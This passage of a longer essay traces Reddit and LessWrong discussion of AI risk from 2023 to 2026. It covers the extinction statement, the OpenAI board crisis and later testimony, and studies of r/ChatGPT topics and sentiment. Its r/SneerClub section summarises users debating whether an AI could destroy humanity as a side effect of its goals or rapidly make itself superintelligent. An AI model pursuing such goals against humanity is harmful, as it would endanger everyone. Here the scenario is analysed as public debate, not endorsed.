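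The last remark suggests that Yudkowsky's reputation hurt the argument even among people who were open to it. It doesn't show that the article caused this, since r/SneerClub had been mocking him for years. Outside Reddit, the article brought the subject to new people. Know Your Meme records that a Fox News correspondent cited it when asking the White House press secretary about the risk of extinction. The article may also have made the debate clearer. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, the computer scientist Aaronson rejected Yudkowsky's position but found it consistent, and was more confused by the people who had signed the pause letter.

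### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May, a popular post on r/technology linked to a Verge report that Hinton had quit Google "with regrets and fears about his life's work". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced the story to a New York Times interview and confirmed the main points. Hinton's immediate worry was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until people could not tell what was true. He also thought that AI systems became more dangerous as companies improved them, and that the competition between Google and Microsoft might be impossible to stop.

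After the interview implied that Hinton had left Google to criticise it, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had "acted very responsibly". He soon said that he might have overreacted and was only correcting a nuance. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his denial the next day.

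The correction makes Hinton look less like a whistleblower, but it doesn't weaken his warning. Leaving his job also made it harder to accuse him of promoting his employer's products. Some people asked whether he was really worried about AGI or whether the newspaper had exaggerated, so Sotala (2023) gathered his statements in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*.

Hinton's standing should have mattered most on r/MachineLearning, whose members worked with methods he had helped to invent, but the forum's reaction is undocumented. The best evidence of how Reddit users treated his authority comes from r/SneerClub a month later, after he had signed the extinction statement.

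### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released that statement on 30 May. Its single sentence puts reducing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including Sam Altman, signed it, according to Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

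A user who enjoyed r/SneerClub's mockery but took the danger seriously asked there whether all these people were wrong or disingenuous. The thread records the arguments well but doesn't reliably show how popular they were. A moderator locked it because the forum was "not debate club", and a user who had defended the worried side said they had been banned. In another thread there about the statement, *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say*, a moderator suspected that outsiders were organising votes.

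Several users thought the signatories were exaggerating for money. One asked whether it was a coincidence that warnings of doom had gone mainstream just as venture capital was drying up. Another replied that it mostly was, because ChatGPT had impressed ordinary people enough to explain the attention. Users were particularly suspicious of Altman and asked why he was still building AI if the risk was so great. Someone pointed out that he held no equity in OpenAI and suggested that he was driven by a messiah complex rather than money.

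The original poster answered that at least two of the signatories were respected researchers whose work the poster knew, and that neither had anything to do with AI safety or any incentive to hype it. The critics then questioned the signatories' competence instead of their motives. One wrote that a physics professor's support would not make perpetual motion more believable. Another said Hinton knew nothing about industrial production, cybersecurity or robotics, all of which matter to whether a computer could end the world.

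This is a fair point about the limits of Hinton's expertise. He could speak with authority about how quickly neural networks were improving and how little anyone understood them, but not about what a hostile system could do with a factory. But the critics claimed no expertise in those fields either, and some were very sure that nothing would happen. The original poster complained that the belief that anyone worried about extinction must be ignorant had become as fixed on r/SneerClub as Yudkowsky's ideas were on LessWrong.

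Others accepted that AI was dangerous but thought the signatories had picked the wrong danger. The first reply in the thread asked whether the poster meant the risk of police using AI to identify dissidents or of a data centre turning into "a magical superintelligence" and killing everyone with a virus. Another user compared the signatories to people who think clean water is boring for Flint, the Michigan city with lead in its pipes, but essential for Mars. Somebody replied that the comparison worked only if the signatories believed Flint would soon stop mattering because everyone would be on Mars. This user did not endorse the signatories' view, but thought they ignored AI's current problems because they expected AI to change so fast that any solution would soon be obsolete.

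The complaint that present harms were neglected fits the one-sentence statement, which mentions none. It fits the pause letter less well, because the letter's main concerns included propaganda and job losses. Zvi had criticised the letter for almost the opposite reason, that it mixed these problems with extinction when the two needed different remedies. The complaint is about how to divide attention and money, and does not address whether extinction is possible.

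A few users did argue about that. One said that chatbots had no intentions, let alone hostile ones. The user who was later banned replied that people worried an AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Another critic attacked the idea that an AI could quickly make itself superintelligent "just by thinking hard enough". The critic said that progress had taken enormous amounts of testing, and that even an AI that did its own research would have to run experiments on the hardware it had. The reply was that nobody had proposed pure thought, and that an AI might do the experimenting very fast. The need for experiments is a good reason to doubt an overnight takeover, but it limits how fast an AI could improve more than how capable it might become.

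### How LessWrong's discussion changed

Under LessWrong's copy of Yudkowsky's article, moderators welcomed disagreement about whether a given policy suited the risk, but sent people who questioned the basics to a separate thread. Doubters could speak more freely on r/SneerClub, where believers risked a ban.

The forum's own discussion was moving towards more immediate dangers. Researchers studied 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. They distinguished abstract risks, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, from tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind, and a program scored each post on both kinds by how close it was in meaning to the examples. The closest sentence counted for 70% of each score and the average across all 32 for the rest. The program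 then assigned the post to the kind with the higher score.

The share of posts about tangible risks rose after ChatGPT's release and rose again, though by less, after GPT-4's. Most authors wrote about both tangible and less tangible risks, so the change did not come from one group of authors replacing another. People on r/SneerClub treated present harms and extinction as competing causes, but many LessWrong authors evidently did not.

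The size of the shift is less certain. One of the example sentences for tangible risk is about getting ChatGPT to produce harmful content, so some posts may have counted as tangible partly because they mentioned ChatGPT, which no post could have done before it existed. The researchers checked the program against human readers on only 40 posts. None of the Reddit studies sorted posts this way, so it is unknown whether r/Futurology or r/singularity moved in the same direction.

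## November: Altman's firing and return, and the talk afterwards

In late September 2023, Sam Altman posted a comment on r/singularity that read "AGI has been achieved internally." He soon edited it to explain that he was "just memeing" and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment". DailyAI reproduced both versions, along with a 26 September post on X that quoted the original. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* traces the sentence Altman borrowed to an account called Jimmy Apples, which had posted it on X on 18 September. Readers had dismissed that post as nonsense, but the same words were harder to ignore when they came from the head of OpenAI, even as a joke.

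Less than two months later, OpenAI's board fired Altman and barely explained why. Anyone who remembered the comment could easily theorize that OpenAI really had built something and that Altman had kept it from the board.

### Five days in November

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, so the directors' first duty was to the mission of building AGI that benefits all of humanity, and investors came second. People therefore had more reason than they would at an ordinary company to think the board might have fired a successful chief executive to protect the world from the company's products.

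On Friday 17 November, four directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as board chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Brockman said he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*).

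On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff in a memo that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they gave no examples. On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI* reproduces the letter, with Murati's name first and Sutskever's twelfth. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

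The employees complained that the directors had never provided written evidence against Altman. According to the employees, the directors had also told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was logically correct, since a nonprofit set up to make AGI safe might do more good by closing than by building something dangerous. But it was a disastrous thing to tell people whose jobs depended on the company and who were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation.

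On the night of 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when he returned (Fortune, 2026), while D'Angelo kept his.

### Rivals, leaks and Q*

Users of r/Futurology and r/technology discussed the announcement soon after it appeared. There is no record of how users of r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT explained it, and too few Reddit posts survive to rank the theories by popularity.

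The best-documented theory was that D'Angelo, the head of Quora, had a financial conflict of interest. On 20 November an r/singularity user asked how he could possibly be on OpenAI's board. Quora had recently launched Poe, a service on which people could build chatbots and earn a share of the revenue. Altman had announced customised chatbots called GPTs, a very similar product, at OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November. The user concluded that D'Angelo had "absolutely nothing to gain from a successful OpenAI" and that the other outside directors needed only to win over Sutskever to have a majority. The post had a score of 355 and 142 comments when Know Your Meme recorded it.

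Its author also admitted to having "no idea about the other 2 board members", but suspected that they had similar business conflicts of interest. Those two were Toner and McCauley, the directors most closely associated with AI safety, but the post does not mention safety.

Another theory came from a supposed leak. A user claiming to be "close to the situation" commented on a Reddit post about Altman's departure that engineers had warned about releasing products without adequate safety reviews, but Altman had ignored them in pursuit of fame and profit. The user said the planned store for GPTs had then "crossed a line". They offered no proof, and a reader who looked through their other comments thought they didn't sound like an insider's.

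The idea of a hidden breakthrough got its biggest boost after the crisis. On 22 November Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some people at the company reportedly believed that a project named Q* (pronounced "Q-star") could be a breakthrough towards AGI. *The Singularity Is Fear* (Pueyo, 2023) quoted the report the next day to support the view that people feared OpenAI was approaching AGI unprepared.

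One Reddit user who read the Reuters story asked why the board would fire Altman if Q* was going to make them a lot of money. Another replied that the directors' goal was safety, not profit, and that Altman had probably hidden how capable Q* was because they might have stopped the work. The reply corrected a misunderstanding, since the independent directors held no shares in OpenAI. It also used the Reuters report to explain the board's complaint about Altman's candour, but the board's statement was so vague that almost any secret would have fitted it.

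Other people blamed effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose followers often consider AI a major threat to humanity. Toner and McCauley both had ties to it. On X, Altman's supporters accused the movement of trying to wreck the company. Users there also shared a theory from the programmers' forum Hacker News that Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of effective altruist causes, was behind the firing, which he denied. There is no record of how far this argument spread in Reddit's AI forums.

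None of the recorded Reddit posts came close to the 11,200 upvotes that r/Futurology's post about the pause letter received in March. A meme on r/dankmemes joking that everyone would lose their jobs now that Altman had lost his got more than 380, slightly more than the accusation against D'Angelo.

### What the witnesses said later

The board's own explanation for firing Altman, his conduct, has held up best. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accusing the company of betraying its charitable purpose. Newsday reported that Toner, in video testimony for the trial in 2026, said the directors had talked about "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". She said one starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. He had been thinking about them for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies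 About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Murati similarly testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

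Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's honesty, and Musk owned a competing AI company. Still, Sutskever, Toner and Murati had different jobs and behaved very differently during the crisis, so their agreement carries some weight. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change into a profit-making business, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

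It is less clear whether safety played a part. During the crisis, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the firing had nothing to do with the company's safety practices, although its managers had not been involved in the decision. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, which made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those procedures were working. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, responded that an outside review had found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Kelly reported Toner's and Taylor's statements in *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*.

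The directors could have fired Altman because they didn't trust him, including his assurances about safety, without believing that any particular product was dangerous. Murati later testified about one such assurance, saying Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Her testimony doesn't establish that the directors acted on that incident, but it makes it hard to separate conduct from safety as neatly as Taylor did. Toner and McCauley concluded from the affair that people could not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, as they argued in The Economist (Fortune, 2024).

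The supposed insider on Reddit was therefore partly right about safety reviews. That doesn't prove the leak was genuine, because many people were guessing that weekend that there had been a dispute over safety. The claim that the GPT store was the breaking point fits the later evidence poorly, since Sutskever's doubts were already about a year old.

The Q* theory is weaker, because a recent discovery can't explain concerns that went back a year, and by Toner's account the firing had no single cause. Reuters' sources may still have been right that researchers wrote a letter, and a letter could have added to the directors' worries.

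Effective altruism probably mattered less than Altman's supporters thought. In *OpenAI*, a commentary on Sutskever's testimony, Zvi (2025) called the crisis primarily a problem of lying and management. He also quoted a commentator who thought that Sutskever and Murati had led the effort and that effective altruists had played a minor role. Zvi takes AI risk very seriously and is sympathetic to the safety-minded directors, but Sutskever's year of doubts is evidence for the same conclusion. The directors with ties to the movement were still necessary, because the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, and the other four all had to agree.

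The r/singularity user had done the same arithmetic, but apparently reversed who had persuaded whom. In Toner's account, Sutskever approached her, and nothing in the later testimony suggests that D'Angelo acted to protect Poe. His conflict of interest was real and it was reasonable to ask about it, but it wasn't evidence of what he had done.

Murati's name was at the top of the employees' letter, which seems at odds with her testimony. She said in June 2026 that she had acted to bring Altman back because OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg interview. Someone could distrust Altman and still think that firing him would destroy the company, so Reddit users who took the letter as proof that the board had no case were reading too much into it.

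### Three years of r/ChatGPT

The crisis was a brief episode in a much longer discussion. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, turned each post into numbers, as the Rochester team had done with comments. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct those numbers from 128 recurring features, using only four per post. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, described each feature in words and labelled the posts that had it.

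A post could therefore count under several subjects, unlike a comment in the Rochester study. The Berkeley team discarded 42 features that were too generic, too rare, or about images and product releases. For each of the other 86, it tracked the share of each day's posts that had the feature.

Mentions of Altman were one of the 86, and these posts were mostly about the firing. The researchers did not examine whose side the posters took. They looked for turning points only at the dates of 12 OpenAI product releases, so their method could not have linked a change in the discussion to the firing.

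The table shows how some of the other subjects changed. For the last column, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily figures and divided its end value by its start value, so 0.28 means a fall of 72%. For subjects that peaked in April 2025, they measured the change up to the peak.

| Subject of post | January 2023 | November 2025, unless noted | Fitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about future development or capabilities | 5.6% | 1.7% | × 0.28 |
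| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% | × 0.20 |
| Societal impacts, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% | × 0.85, not significant |
| Societal collapse and existential threats | 1.9% | 1.3% (April 2025) | × 0.91, not significant after correction |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% | × 1.7 |
| Attachment to or companionship with AI | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | × 4.8 |
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% | × 5.1 |

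Dai and colleagues attribute the fall in predictions to lost novelty, since by 2025 another improvement in ChatGPT no longer seemed worth posting about. Requests for help changed in a similar way. The share that were questions about how to use ChatGPT or requests for guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while complaints that it wasn't working as expected became more common.

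This is much better evidence that the novelty faded than that people worried less. Posts about society and risk kept almost the same share of the forum while speculation about future capabilities collapsed. The share of posts about societal collapse and existential threats was lower in April 2025 than in January 2023, but the decline was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 86 features at once. The fitted trend for that share rises at first, falls during 2023, then climbs slowly to the 2025 peak. The two turns in 2023 are uncertain, since they appeared in only 54 and 50 of 100 random resamplings of the posts.

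It is also unclear how many posts in that category expressed worry. The researchers grouped features by how they changed and which posts they shared, and this one was grouped with creative writing, films and religion. Some of the posts may have been stories about the end of the world, or conversations in which a user got ChatGPT to imagine it.

Emotional attachment, which r/bing's users had shown towards Sydney in early 2023, became far more common on r/ChatGPT. The rise began around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which many users found warm and personal. Concern about attachment also grew, at least among posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", where the share discussing psychological effects on people rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025.

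### More complaints, but about what?

Opinion of OpenAI worsened over the same period. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) of Delft University of Technology collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about AI companies and their products. They used a language model to identify which AI systems each post mentioned and, if it mentioned only one, to rate the post's sentiment towards it as positive, neutral or negative. On 150 posts that people had also labelled, the model had an F1 score of 0.82, better than the 0.7 in the Rochester study.

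Negative posts rose from 27% of all posts about OpenAI and its models in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Neutral posts fell from about 45% to 33%, and the share of positive posts hardly changed.

The figures mostly reflect satisfaction with products rather than growing fear of AI, which should have worsened opinion of other companies' models too. Opinion of Google's did worsen, though more slowly. But negative posts about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, and positive ones rose from 20% to 35%. Rahimzadeh and colleagues connect the improvement with Claude Code, a programming tool that users liked. People who believed that advanced AI might kill everyone would have little reason to fear a company less because its programming tool worked well.

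Some of the anger at OpenAI came from people who were fond of its AI. After the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT in about a week that complained about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 30.5% of them involved therapy, companionship or some other emotional tie. Posts grieving for GPT-4o would count as negative about OpenAI, although they express attachment to an AI rather than fear of it.

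For a smaller analysis in early 2026, an analyst looked directly for posts about AI safety by searching all of Reddit for 40 phrases, including "AI safety", "AI alignment", "EU AI Act" and "AI replace jobs". The analyst kept 6,374 posts from 29 January to 1 March, used a clustering program to sort them into groups, and could interpret 23 of the groups. Their topics included job losses, regulation, distrust of AI companies, technical safety, and philosophical arguments about personhood and alignment. The largest group held only about 10% of the posts. The most negative groups were about immediate problems, such as losing work to AI, machine-written spam and cheating in schools.

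The analyst concluded that Reddit users' most pressing concerns were near-term and not primarily existential. That is plausible, but the search phrases partly determined the result, since a search for "AI replace jobs" will find people worried about their jobs. The negativity scores measured tone, so they could miss someone calmly explaining why they expect AI to cause human extinction. Nobody collected a matching sample in 2023, so the analysis cannot show whether existential worry had grown or shrunk since then.
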